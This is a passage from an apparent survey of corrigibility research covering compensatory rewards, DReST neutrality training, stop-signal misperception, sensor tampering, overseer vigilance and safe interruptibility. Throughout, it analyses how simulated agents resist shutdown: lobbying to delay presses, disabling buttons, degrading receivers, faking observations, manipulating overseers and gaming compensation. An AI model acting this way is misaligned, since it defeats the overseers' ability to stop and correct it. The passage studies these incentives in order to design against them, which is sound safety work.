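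The proof requires that the agent can't influence the event, so it doesn't cover most stop buttons, which people press in response to what the agent does. With such a button, the constant is a fixed payoff for being stopped, and the agent may again gain by preventing or provoking a press.

For a seamless transition from a reward R to a new reward R′, the agent receives a one-off corrective reward just after the change:

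C = (best expected value under R) − (expected value under R′).

Both values are calculated from the situation at that moment. The correction gives the agent what it could have earned had the reward stayed the same, and subtracts what it stands to earn under the new one. When the concert robot moves from the door to the bar, the correction cancels its gain from having handed out extra wristbands. The robot therefore gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough while it works at the door, and serves anyone who has one once it is at the bar.

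This method needs reliable estimates of both values from the agent's own model. If designers calculated a correction of 10 from their model but the agent expected to lose 12 by its own, the agent would still expect a net loss of 2 and have a reason to avoid it. Armstrong and O'Rourke also point out that the agent would lose nothing by deleting the correction from its reward. They suggest cancelling slightly less than the full value of R′, which gives the agent a small reason to keep the correction. When only the policy changes and the reward stays the same, the Q-learning rule needs no correction.

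### Holtman's car factory

Koen Holtman applies much the same correction to a stop button in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*. A simulated agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. At each step it can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 points each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 each. After six steps, people press a button that makes each petrol car worth −2. The agent can give up one car per step to lobby for an earlier or later press. It knows exactly how its world works, so it always finds the plan with the highest score.

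Without a correction, the agent lobbied to delay the press whenever it could, and with enough influence it put off the press for the whole run. Holtman could stop the lobbying by making electric cars worth exactly 2 points after the press. At 1.5 points the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. With the correction, the agent calculated the balancing reward itself when the press came, and it didn't lobby at any of the five levels of influence in the comparison.

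The moment from which the agent calculates the payment matters a good deal. Holtman also simulated the version from Soares and colleagues, in which the agent calculates the payment from the step before the press, using what it would expect given no press. In this factory the agent can be certain that a press is coming, so "no press" has a probability of zero and the formula is undefined. When Holtman set the undefined value to zero, the agent went back to lobbying.

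Dropping the condition but still starting one step back caused a subtler error. If the agent had just spent a step lobbying and building nine petrol cars, the calculation counted each car at both 2 points and −2 points, and gave the agent the total difference of 36 points. Since the agent valued early rewards more than late ones, it lobbied to bring the press forward and get the 36 points sooner.

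Holtman's correction starts from the state of the factory when the button is pressed, which also solves most of the coin problem. In another simulation, the agent could gamble a step's production, making 20 cars if it won and none if it lost. The bet came with an arm that pressed the button after a loss. The agent designed by Soares and colleagues gambled even with a 30% chance of winning, while Holtman's never gambled when its chance was below 50%. Holtman's agent did gamble when the odds were good, and the arm still pressed the button if it lost. Holtman proposes making the agent give up a lot to build such an arm and letting it take the same bet without one.

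The "utility preservation" in the title means preserving the agent's reward function. Soares and colleagues place the utility function outside the modelled world, where nothing can change it, while Holtman places it inside, where the agent can rewrite or lose it. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function will usually avoid this, because a successor with different goals would score lower on that function. Holtman proves that the agent also protects the part of the reward function that applies after a button press, as long as there is some chance of a press.

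Protecting the reward function doesn't protect the equipment the agent needs to obey it. In one run, a fault was going to disable electric car production at step 10, and the agent could prevent it by giving up one car. The corrected agent didn't do this, because it planned as if it would keep building petrol cars. It was also indifferent between building a second petrol line that people could stop and one they couldn't.

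Holtman therefore adds a penalty of 10,000 points that applies whenever the agent couldn't earn at least 5 points under its post-press reward. The penalty also counts in the imagined future used to calculate the compensation, so a press doesn't cancel it and the agent can't avoid it by changing when the press happens. With this penalty, the agent paid for the repair and built the stoppable line. Giving the agent only 90% of the compensation also led it to build the stoppable line, but it then lobbied a little to delay the press.

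Holtman proves that, under certain conditions, the resulting agent acts on its ordinary reward before a press and on its post-press reward afterwards. It may still tamper with the button, because indifference removes only the motive that comes from the press itself, and any side benefit can supply a new one. The agent pressed or disabled the button when doing so raised a step's car production by 1%, and left it alone when doing so lowered production by 1%. Designers therefore have to make sure that tampering always has a downside for the agent, for example by protecting the button with encryption that would take a lot of resources to break.

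Several other incentives remain:

- **Wasted investment.** The agent gave up a step of production to improve the petrol line just before the press, although it could foresee that it would never use the improvement.
- **Bribes.** Offered six extra petrol cars to delete its correction, the agent accepted and then lobbied for delay. A 10,000-point penalty for changing its reward function raised the price to about 5,000 cars. But a large penalty also makes threats against the reward function effective, and may lead the agent to spend heavily on unlikely dangers such as meteorites.
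- **Self-sabotage.** The correction subtracts what the agent would earn under its post-press reward, so the agent gains by making that figure look small. In one simulation it built a device that would hold up electric car production if it ever detected an agent running on the post-press reward alone. Such an agent existed only in the calculation, so the device raised the compensation without slowing the real factory. Holtman rewrote the calculation so that the device could no longer tell the two apart.
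- **Partial helpers.** The penalty for unstoppable machines works only if the post-press reward counts what they make. A helper that builds petrol engines, for instance, adds no finished petrol cars, so the agent has no particular reason to make it stoppable.

For this last case, Holtman relies on the expectation that an advanced agent will have an incentive to keep control of its helpers in case its plans change. That is plausible for helpers the agent expects to redirect, but it isn't part of the proof. So the claim to have met the requirement on helpers and successors is weaker than the claim to have removed the direct incentive to lobby.

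### Agents that compare only runs of equal length

Compensation is hard to apply to a trained network, which may have no explicit utility function to correct. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) instead train agents to have the incomplete preferences Thornley proposed, which rank runs of the same length but not runs of different lengths. They say an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

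Their reward is called DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same small game many times in a row, and in each round it can collect coins and choose between a shorter and a longer run. In round i, a coin of value c earns

reward = λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here n is how many times the agent has already chosen a run of this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1 and is 0.9 in the experiments.

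The fraction (i − 1)/k is the number of times the agent would have chosen each length if it had divided its earlier rounds evenly. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the long run three times and the short run once. In round 5, the exponent for the long run is 3 − 2 = 1, which multiplies its reward by 0.9. The exponent for the short run is 1 − 2 = −1, which multiplies its reward by about 1.11. The agent earns more by choosing the length it has chosen less often. Because it can't observe or remember the earlier rounds, it can't alternate, so its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability. Dividing by m keeps it from favouring the long run because there are more coins to collect.

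Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises this reward over two or more rounds is perfectly "neutral" and perfectly "useful". Neutrality measures how random the choice of length is, using Shannon entropy:

neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) × log₂ Pr(l),

where Pr(l) is the probability of choosing length l. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even choice and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, judged against the best possible result for a run of the length it chose.

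Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent trained to choose at random between shorter and longer runs would not therefore resist shutdown half the time in the real world. Real choices only shift the probabilities of shorter and longer runs, they say, and resisting shutdown normally means giving something up. An agent that gave something up to make one length more likely, despite having no preference between them, would be like a person who decides to settle something by tossing a coin and then pays to bias it. They expect training to remove such self-defeating behaviour, though they call their fuller argument "somewhat speculative".

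*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes the intended result as an agent that acts as if it can't affect its chance of being shut down at any moment. An agent with a compensatory reward instead acts as if it will never be shut down. This difference affects planning, because an agent that takes its chance of an early shutdown as given still has reason to do well in short runs.

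### Results in gridworlds and language models

The 2025 experiments used simple agents that learned a separate table of action probabilities for each small grid. In the main example, a run lasted four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. Agents with an ordinary reward almost always pressed the button and took the most valuable coin. DReST agents pressed it about half the time and, whether or not they pressed it, took the most valuable coin they could reach. DReST agents scored 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness, while ordinary agents scored 0.20 and 0.94. Both learned to collect coins about as quickly.

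In practice, designers may not know the m in the formula. Thornley and colleagues left it out in another test, keeping one coin's value at 1 and varying the other's. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10. An agent that scores 0.5 is not very neutral, since it chooses the same one of two lengths about 89% of the time, but they argue that even a fairly biased choice would discourage agents from giving up reward to get longer runs.

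Cullen and colleagues then turned to neural networks, which they tested on grids not used in training. They also trained a language model on multiple-choice versions of the game and reported a neutrality of 0.96. A later review found that some of the language-model results were partly due to the order of the options. *Towards shutdownable agents*, revised in October 2026, reruns those tests with larger models, shuffled options and some reasoning before each answer.

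In the revised results, the DReST gridworld agents scored about 0.75 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness on new grids. Ordinary agents scored zero for neutrality and 0.64 to 0.67 for usefulness. The ordinary agents had been more useful on the training grids, so they had probably fitted those grids too closely. Choosing at random may have kept the DReST agents from doing the same.

The language models chose when a run would end and how well to do a piece of work, such as a summary of a legal case. All of them nearly always chose the better work for a given length, but their neutrality differed widely:

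| Model | Before training | Ordinary reward | DReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.88 |

Another test bears more directly on resisting shutdown. In one example, a model had a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with work scoring 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with work scoring 9. By spending time on a script to manage its own running, it could raise the chance of a late shutdown to 75%, but its work would then score only 1 if shutdown came early and 7 if it came late. A neutral agent should refuse to write the script because it makes the work worse at either length, even though it raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5.

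Compared with ordinary training, DReST training lowered by 5 to 20 percentage points the share of answers in which the model gave something up to influence shutdown. When there was little to gain from influencing shutdown, the reduction was 17 to 27 points. The models had trained only on choices with certain outcomes, so this is evidence that the behaviour carries over to uncertain ones. But the reduction was partial, and the written test questions stated the odds and what the model would give up. A working agent would have to notice for itself that an action affects its shutdown.

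### What neutrality costs

The usefulness score does not reflect the loss of performance that Thorstad objects to. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100. An agent that always extends its run collects 100. A neutral agent extends it half the time and collects 50.5 on average, yet it also gets a perfect score, because it collects every coin available in each run. The loss grows without limit as more coins are added to the long run.

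Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a person who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they will be better off if they haven't paid their taxes. This person ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, the neutral agent makes the best of whatever time it has and ignores that it could get more.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. They reject that measure because an agent could score well on it only by always preferring the longer run, and such an agent might resist shutdown. Even so, an indifferent agent collects fewer coins on average than one that always prefers the longer run.

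A better reply is that the agent in Thorstad's example sets its own running time, while in most jobs people would set it. A neutral agent can still work hard in the time it has, and Thornley and colleagues note that it can prefer to finish a task sooner. Neutrality mainly makes the agent less useful for work where it should keep itself running. A neutral warehouse robot wouldn't interrupt a delivery to recharge its battery if the only benefit were a longer run. Its designers would have to reward recharging as part of the job or have someone plug it in.

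## When the reward follows recognition and not the intervention itself

Compensatory rewards and neutral agents both address an agent's motive to change whether people stop it. But if the reward changes only when the agent registers a stop, the agent can also gain by registering more or fewer stops than people make. The supervisor would press the stop button as often as before, but the agent's reward would no longer match the number of presses.

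### What a missed stop is worth

Suppose staff stop the warehouse robot on half its trips, whatever it does. A trip pays 10 if the robot recognises no stop and 2 if it recognises one, and its receiver picks up every press. The expected reward is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Now suppose that by giving up 1 point on every trip, the robot can make its receiver so poor that it picks up only one press in five. It then recognises a stop on 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of trips, and its expected reward is

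0.9 × (10 − 1) + 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 8.2.

Staff still press the button on half the trips, so anyone checking whether the robot influenced its supervisors would find no effect.

The robot's gain from failing to recognise stops is the rate of intervention, times the drop in the share of stops it recognises, times the difference between the two payoffs. Here that is 0.5 × 0.8 × 8 = 3.2 points, so the robot does better with a bad receiver if it loses less than 3.2 points by getting one.

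If the rewards are reversed, with 2 for an undisturbed trip and 10 for a recognised stop, the robot gains from false alarms. Suppose it can give up 1 point to make the receiver report a press on four-fifths of the trips without one. It then recognises a stop on 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% of trips, and its expected reward again rises from 6 to 8.2. Halting for no reason is safer than ignoring people, but it makes the robot bad at moving parcels.

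The example assumes that a robot can keep earning reward after it misses a stop signal. An agent benefits from missing the signal when stopping depends on its cooperation. But if the button cuts the power, the trip ends whatever the software registers, and the robot gains nothing from a bad receiver.

This incentive also depends on the gap between the payoffs, so full compensation removes it along with the other two. But a compensated robot also has no reason to maintain its receiver, and would let the receiver fail if that saved a hundredth of a point. Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* therefore adds a sixth requirement to the five from Soares and colleagues: the agent should maintain the sensors and actuators it needs to shut down at least minimally well. The 10,000-point penalty in Holtman's car factory only partly achieves this. The penalty concerns what the agent could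 earn after a button press, when it no longer needs to detect one, so it protects the electric car line but not the sensor that detects the press.

### Altered sensors, averted eyes and drifting recognisers

An agent can misperceive interventions because it has altered a sensor, because it isn't looking, or because training has made its recogniser worse, and each of these problems needs a different fix.

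A reward function usually takes observations as input, not the world itself, and relies on some relationship between the two. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues say that an agent tampers with the function's input if it pushes that relationship outside the range the designers intended. This definition covers altered sensors. In their example, an agent in a small grid earns reward for the diamonds it can see in a goal area and loses reward for rocks. It can also stick pictures of diamonds over parts of its camera lens. The highest-scoring policy is to cover the whole view with fake diamonds and then walk to the goal.

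An agent that tampers with its observations can no longer see where it is going. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has some reason to keep its observations accurate when its reward function uses the same ones, and that the incentive to tamper is stronger when the reward function uses separate observations. A dedicated stop receiver is a bad case because it gives the robot no information that helps it deliver parcels. This is a reason to send stop commands over a channel the robot needs for its work, such as the one that gives it addresses.

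An AI can avoid recognizing an intervention without damaging its sensors, simply by not looking. For example, a robot that staff stop with hand signals could prefer routes on which its camera faces the wall. This may not count as tampering, because designers expect the view to change when a robot turns its head, but it lowers the probability of recognition just as tampering would.

An agent ordinarily has no reason to avoid free information, because it can ignore what it learns. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define the value of an observation by comparing the best result the agent can get with it and without it. An observation that only informs a decision can't make the best result worse. But recognising a stop also lowers the robot's reward, so the robot may give something up to avoid recognising it.

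Drift can happen without the agent choosing it. Suppose a neural network judges from camera images whether someone is signalling a stop, and the robot's reward trains that network along with the rest of the policy. In the example above, each percentage point of stops that the network misses adds 0.04 to the average reward, so training will tend to favour small changes that make it miss a few more, even if nothing in the robot represents supervisors or plans to escape them. The obvious fix is to train the network on labelled records of real interventions and keep the robot's reward from adjusting it. A related problem arises when language models are trained against monitors.

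Perception can also fail for reasons unrelated to reward. In *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) observe that earlier work on interruptible agents assumed perfect perception and that people could interrupt the agent in any state. They describe an agent that people can interrupt in one state but not in another. If a fault or an attacker makes the second state look like the first, an agent that always takes the action it has learned is best will keep repeating one that traps it in the second state, where it loses reward and nobody can interrupt it. They propose keeping a small, permanent chance that the agent takes a different action, which eventually gets it out. The agent then follows its best policy a little less often, and designers have to exclude disastrous actions, such as driving off a cliff, from the random ones.

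### Finding the incentive in a diagram

A causal influence diagram shows which of these routes to reward are possible under a given design. It consists of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the reward or utility it maximises, and circles for everything else. An arrow into a circle or diamond means that the node it comes from can causally affect the node it points to. An arrow into a square, usually dotted, means that the agent knows the value of the node it comes from when it decides. The diagram gives only the structure, so calculating numerical results requires adding probabilities for each node.

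In the robot's diagram, a square represents its first action. Arrows lead from it to two circles, the condition of the receiver and progress on the delivery. A third circle is the supervisor's press. Arrows run from the press and the receiver's condition to a fourth circle, the recognised stop. The recognised stop and the delivery both have arrows to the diamond, the reward. A dotted arrow runs from the recognised stop to a second square, the robot's next action, which also affects the delivery.

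Staff press the button on half the trips regardless, so no arrow runs from the robot's first action to the press. Without a path through the press to the reward, the robot has no incentive to prevent or provoke one. But there is a path

action → receiver → recognised stop → reward,

and so it may have an incentive to misperceive one. Everitt and colleagues find the same pattern in their general diagram of input tampering, where the agent's action affects how observations depend on the world, and the observations determine the reward.

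*Agent Incentives* distinguishes "value of control" from an "instrumental control incentive". A variable has value of control if the agent could do better by setting it, even if the agent has no way to do so. For example, the robot would gain from controlling the supervisor's finger, but its actions can't affect the finger. An instrumental control incentive requires that the agent both benefit from changing the variable and be able to change it, as the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains. The formal test changes one variable to the value it would have had under a different action, leaves out that action's other effects, and checks whether expected utility changes. If only the receiver gets worse, the robot's expected reward rises from 6 to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. The point that the robot gives up affects the reward separately, through the delivery, so the test leaves it out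 and measures only the 3.2 points gained through the receiver.

The incentive reverses if one arrow in the causal diagram is moved so that the reward depends directly on the supervisor's press instead of on the recognised stop. The receiver can then affect the reward only through what the robot does next. According to a rule from Everitt and colleagues, if every path from a variable to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative. So the robot would no longer gain by breaking its receiver and might, if anything, gain by repairing it.

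This analysis is only as reliable as the diagram, because every missing arrow is an assumption. If a designer forgets that certain routes take the robot behind thick walls, the diagram will rule out an incentive that the real robot has.

### Agents that control what they observe

The theory of agents that manipulate their own observations is older than the diagrams. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations of the world. At each step, the agent chooses both an ordinary action and a small program that transforms its next observation. They asked which of four idealised agents would use the box.

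A reinforcement-learning agent, whose reward is part of its observation, sets the reward to its maximum of 1 and leaves everything else alone. It does so even if it is unsure that the box exists. Let P be its confidence that there is a box, and r the average reward it expects without using one. Using the box is worth more than P. Declining is worth less than P × r + (1 − P), which generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

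P > 1/(2 − r).

An agent expecting 60% of the maximum reward, like the warehouse robot with its 6 out of 10, would use the box by the time it was about 71% sure of it.

An agent whose goal is defined by its observations would feed itself the observations that count as success. An agent rewarded for predicting its next observation would feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict. Ring and Orseau found that only a knowledge-seeking agent avoids constantly making up its own observations, because it can learn nothing about the world from them.

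The reinforcement-learning agent is the most worrying of the four because it changes only the reward signal and, unlike the goal-seeker and the predictor, can still observe the world. Ring and Orseau also consider an agent whose code the environment can modify. Once such an agent can give itself maximum reward, the remaining threat is a change to its code, and in a simplified case its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent that cares only about survival. An agent that had falsified its reward might therefore still watch its supervisors closely.

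These results concern ideal agents with unlimited computing power. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that the arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs. Hibbard proposes calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its raw observations. With this approach, an agent that remembers covering its lens with pictures of diamonds has no reason to believe it has found any.

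The warehouse robot shows how this helps. If it has degraded its receiver, it receives no signal on 90% of trips. But it accounts for how bad the receiver is, so on a quiet trip it still estimates a 0.4/0.9 = 44% chance that somebody pressed the button. If its reward weights the two payoffs by that probability, a quiet trip is worth about 5.4 and a trip with a signal is worth 1, both after subtracting the 1 point it gave up. The average is 5. An intact receiver gives 6, so the robot does not degrade it.

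The weighting is essential. If a stop instead counts as recognised only when the robot is more than 50% sure of one, the quiet trips, where it is 44% sure, count as undisturbed, and the expected reward rises back to 8.2. A designer could easily introduce such a cut-off without thinking of it as a change to the robot's incentives.

The method also needs accurate beliefs and a reward function that can interpret them correctly. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent could otherwise exploit the reward function by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. If further training changes how the network encodes its beliefs, the same reward function may also start to encourage the opposite behaviour. Hibbard's essay *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* answers the worry about accuracy by arguing that an agent with a bad model of the world will have much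 simpler problems, like someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. That seems right for large errors, but it is less reassuring for a model that is accurate about everything except whether someone has said stop, which is the kind of model that rewarded drift would produce.

### When the supervisor stops noticing

The supervisor is also part of the chain and can miss things. When a robot distracts its supervisor, the person registers less than has happened, as the machine did in the earlier case. Here the robot prevents an intervention rather than misperceiving one.

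Carey and Everitt define the properties that would keep the whole chain working. An agent is obedient if it and any helpers it has created would certainly shut down whenever the human requested it, even in situations where the agent's behaviour makes a request unlikely. The human is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever their information implies that letting the agent continue would be worse, on average, than stopping it. An agent is shutdown instructable if it is obedient, ensures that the human is vigilant, and is cautious, which is their name for the safeguard against agents that make themselves indispensable. They prove that such an agent has a non-negative expected value for the human.

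Vigilance depends on what the human can see, but the average in the definition reflects how the agent actually behaves. If a robot always hides its spills, a supervisor who sees a clean floor and lets it continue may not be vigilant, because the clean floor doesn't show whether the robot spilled anything. A supervisor with almost no information can still be vigilant by always requesting shutdown. Better information mainly lets people be vigilant with fewer shutdown requests.

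Obedience alone doesn't protect people when a supervisor misses a danger. Suppose a warehouse robot obeys every order, but one trip in four will end in an accident unless the supervisor stops it. An accident is worth −20 to the people in the warehouse, a safe delivery 4, and a stopped trip 0. If the supervisor catches every bad trip, the average value per trip is 0.75 × 4 = 3. If the supervisor misses half of them, the average falls to 0.5, and if the supervisor misses them all, it falls to −2.

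Indifference doesn't solve this. In one of Carey and Everitt's counterexamples, an agent can get a little extra reward by manipulating its overseer, who then sometimes fails to request a shutdown they would have wanted. An agent with a compensatory reward manipulates the overseer because it values the extra reward and ignores the effect on shutdown requests. An agent with "causal indifference", which prepares for shutdown but plans as if it couldn't affect whether anyone requests one, does the same. Both agents still obey any requests they receive.

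Carey and Everitt use the term shutdown alignment for an agent that shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. This suits jobs where constant supervision is impractical. But a chatbot could meet the definition by manipulating its user, working out what the user really wants, and then doing the opposite of the request it distorted. If the user came to care mainly about being obeyed, this chatbot would make them worse off than if it had shut down.

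Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and guaranteed vigilance are together equivalent to a strong form of human control. Under this form of control, the agent remains at least as good as shutdown even if people's values and behaviour change, provided that the change doesn't make them less vigilant. If there is any chance of a lapse, then there are some human values under which the lapse makes the agent worse than shutdown. They prove this by choosing values that make that one lapse terrible. This explains why no weaker condition can give a guarantee, but it doesn't show that an occasional missed glance in a warehouse is dangerous. Carey and Everitt leave open how close to certainty is close enough.

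Clark gives a reason to expect trouble here even from an agent that cares about human welfare, which is that the people who can override it may be a tiny part of humanity. If its goal adds up everyone's welfare equally, and ten people in a town of 100,000 hold the override, harm to those ten counts for one part in 10,000. If the agent took control of these overseers, they would formally keep their veto but never use it. Under Clark's assumptions, concern for their welfare deters the agent from doing this only if their share of the population is at least as large as the share of its goal that it would recover. If it stood to recover 1%, a thousand people in the town would need to hold the override.

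Like Clark's result about the override penalty, the argument assumes an agent that sees no value in being corrected. An agent that does see value in it loses something by disabling its overseers, and that loss doesn't shrink with their number. Clark regards this as the most important way to avoid the conclusion, and also concedes that people disagree about how often real agents are so settled in their goals that they see no value in correction.

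Carey and Everitt offer an algorithm that maximises reward with obedience, vigilance and caution as hard constraints, and it guarantees shutdown instructability if any policy can achieve it. But vigilance and caution are defined in terms of what is good for the human, so an agent could check them exactly only if it already knew the human's values. If designers could specify those values, they could have the agent pursue them directly. More practical substitutes include having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan, training agents to spell out the consequences of their plans, and using tools that detect lying from a model's internal workings. These could help keep people informed, but none guarantees vigilance.

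### Triggers, silence and rewards tied to the event

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) lists triggers that the agent can't manipulate as one remedy. Armstrong and O'Rourke's random spot checks are an example. If a timer or a random draw determines when the robot stops for inspection, the robot can't hasten or delay it.

An emergency stop can't be independent of the robot's behaviour, because its purpose is to respond to what the robot does. Even with a scheduled inspection, where the robot can't change the schedule, it can still gain from a receiver that misses the signal if its reward depends on whether it registers the inspection.

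Treating silence as a stop command is a more direct way to discourage damage to the receiver. In the arrangement from *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, a control centre sends permissions to continue, signed with a cryptographic key that the agent doesn't have. A robot that breaks its receiver now registers a stop on every trip. If the payoffs are 10 and 2, and breaking the receiver takes 1 point off the reward, the robot's expected reward falls from 6 to 1.

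Treating silence as a stop makes matters worse if the reward for stopping is higher than the reward for the task. With the two rewards reversed, a robot with a broken receiver gets 9 instead of 6, and breaking a receiver is generally much easier than faking a particular signal. So this remedy suits designs in which the reward for stopping is no higher than the reward for the task.

It also turns every radio fault into a shutdown, which is a nuisance for a warehouse robot but could be dangerous for a system that runs an electricity network. Carey and Everitt give such a system as an example of a machine that people can't safely just switch off. The agent can also still gain if permission continues when it should have stopped. Holtman relies on encryption and on physical and institutional security to make the permission messages very hard to counterfeit, but doesn't claim that counterfeiting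 is impossible. The proofs in that paper assume that sensors aren't deceived, and leave "perception hacking" out of scope.

Basing the reward on the intervention itself is the most complete way to address misperception. If the reward is tied to the supervisor's actual press, the robot gets 6 points with a good receiver and 5 with a bad one. This is easiest during training, when separate software can log each press and calculate the reward. Once the robot plans for itself, it has to estimate whether a press occurred, so the design depends on honest beliefs, as Hibbard's does. This change doesn't remove the incentives to prevent or provoke a press, so designers still have to balance the rewards for each outcome.

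In principle, a reward function could instead depend on everything the agent has done and seen, including the moment it covered its lens. Everitt and colleagues show that if a fixed policy can reliably do the task, some reward function of this kind avoids the problem, because it can reward the agent for following that policy. But a designer who already had such a policy would have little need to train an agent.

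A different remedy, current-reward evaluation, addresses changes to the reward function itself. The agent, like the one in Holtman's factory, scores each plan with its current reward function, so it gains nothing by rewriting that function to give higher rewards.

In a second grid from Everitt and colleagues, the agent should collect diamonds, but its reward function wrongly favours rocks until the agent passes a user who corrects the function. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain cells. An ordinary reward-maximiser sets the function to reward both and collects both. An agent that uses current-reward evaluation and foresees that its future self will obey the new function avoids the user and the cells, and keeps collecting rocks. If the agent instead plans as if its current function will govern all its later actions, it neither avoids the user nor steps on the cells,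 and it collects diamonds after the correction. People who want to be able to correct a machine need this last version, although the foresighted agent is better at protecting its reward function from accidents.

Current-reward evaluation doesn't prevent an agent from deceiving its sensors. If the robot's present reward function gives it 10 whenever it has recognised no stop, a plan that ruins the receiver scores as well under that function as under any later one. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two remedies, using current-reward evaluation to protect the reward function and belief-based rewards to protect its input. In theory, the combination works if the agent's reward function and model of the world affect its surroundings only through its actions. That condition fails if other people or machines can read the robot's reward function and respond to it, because the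 robot might then gain by changing the function to influence them.

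## Learning rules that leave interruptions out

An agent that learns by trial and error can come to avoid interruptions even if nobody has attached a reward or penalty to them. Each interruption deprives it of reward it would otherwise have earned, and the learning rule may then make it less likely to repeat whatever it did beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong propose leaving the reward unchanged, with no penalty or compensatory reward, and changing what the agent learns from an interruption.

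### How a learner comes to avoid being stopped

Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse, or 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, and it gets no reward for the trip. A trip outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in and sort. The staff shut it down only to keep it dry, but the robot learns from the shutdowns as if they were part of the job.

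A learner may also find a way to stop the interruptions. The blue-cell agent in *Enter the Matrix* did not disable its button when the presses began only after training. When Riedl and Harrison included button presses in training, the agent learned to walk to the button, disable it and then go to the blue cell, where it earned 10 points per step instead of losing 1. It earned 9,945 points per trial, only 22 fewer than it could earn if nobody ever pressed the button.

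An agent can learn to avoid interventions without recognising them. Riedl and Harrison point out that hiding the interruption button from the agent's sensors wouldn't be enough. An agent that happens to lock a door may find that its trials last longer and earn more reward, and it will then keep locking the door.

*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* warns that deleting every interrupted trial from the training data can bias what the agent learns. Suppose one corridor leads to a delivery worth 10 half the time and to a dead end worth nothing the other half, while another corridor always leads to a delivery worth 7. The first corridor is worth 5 on average, so the robot should take the second. But if staff always stop the robot at the dead end and the designers delete those trials, only the successes remain, and the first corridor appears to be worth 10.

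### An interruption as a change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong propose making the interruption part of the agent instead of part of its world. When someone presses the button, the agent's own software temporarily replaces its policy with another one. The learning rule then receives the same data as if the agent had decided to back away by itself. Their scheme has three parts:

- **The interruption function, I**, takes everything that has happened so far and returns a number from 0 to 1. It might return 1 when a signed signal arrives from a remote control, and 0 otherwise.
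- **The interruption policy** determines what the agent does while interrupted, such as standing still or moving away from an edge.
- **The bound, θ**, limits how often the agent switches to the interruption policy. It starts below 1 and rises towards 1 over time.

At each step, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ × I and its ordinary policy otherwise.

While θ is below 1, the agent sometimes ignores the button. This is deliberate, because an agent that people always stop at the same place can never learn what lies beyond it. One schedule that satisfies the proof is θ = 1 − c/log(t), where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the agent would still ignore the button about 7% of the time after a million steps and about 5% of the time after a billion. A smaller c makes the agent ignore the button less often from the start but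 slows its exploration. For an emergency stop, even a small chance of being ignored is a serious drawback.

The definition of safe interruptibility compares two policies in the situations the interrupted agent actually reaches: the ordinary policy it has learned so far, and the best policy for a world in which nobody will interrupt it again. The agent is safely interruptible if, for any interruption function and any interruption policy, some schedule raises θ to 1 while the difference in value between the two policies shrinks to zero. A weaker version requires only that the average difference over time shrinks to zero. Under either version, interruptions may still influence the agent along the way.

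Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state world to show why this rules out an agent that simply maximizes its reward. The discount factor is 0.5, so each step of delay halves a reward's value. Action *a* gives a reward of 1 in both states, and taking it in state 1 leads to state 2. Action *b* gives 0.9 in state 1 and keeps the agent there. In state 2, an interruption forces the agent to take *b*, which gives no reward there.

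Without interruptions, the best policy is always to take *a*, which is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If people interrupt the agent at least half the time in state 2, the average reward at the second step is at most 0.5. Even with full reward at every later step, the total would be at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75, and further interruptions would lower it. Taking *b* in state 1 forever is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + … = 1.8.

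An agent that counts interruptions therefore learns to take *b*. It never enters state 2, so nobody interrupts it, and its reward stays 0.2 below that of the best uninterrupted policy however long it learns. A safely interruptible agent learns to take *a* and earns less than 1.75 while the interruptions continue. Its designers give up some reward so that the agent doesn't learn to avoid interruption.

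### Q-learning and Sarsa

Whether an agent counts interruptions can depend on a single term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of values, Q(s, a), which estimate the total discounted reward for taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the old estimate part of the way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × target.

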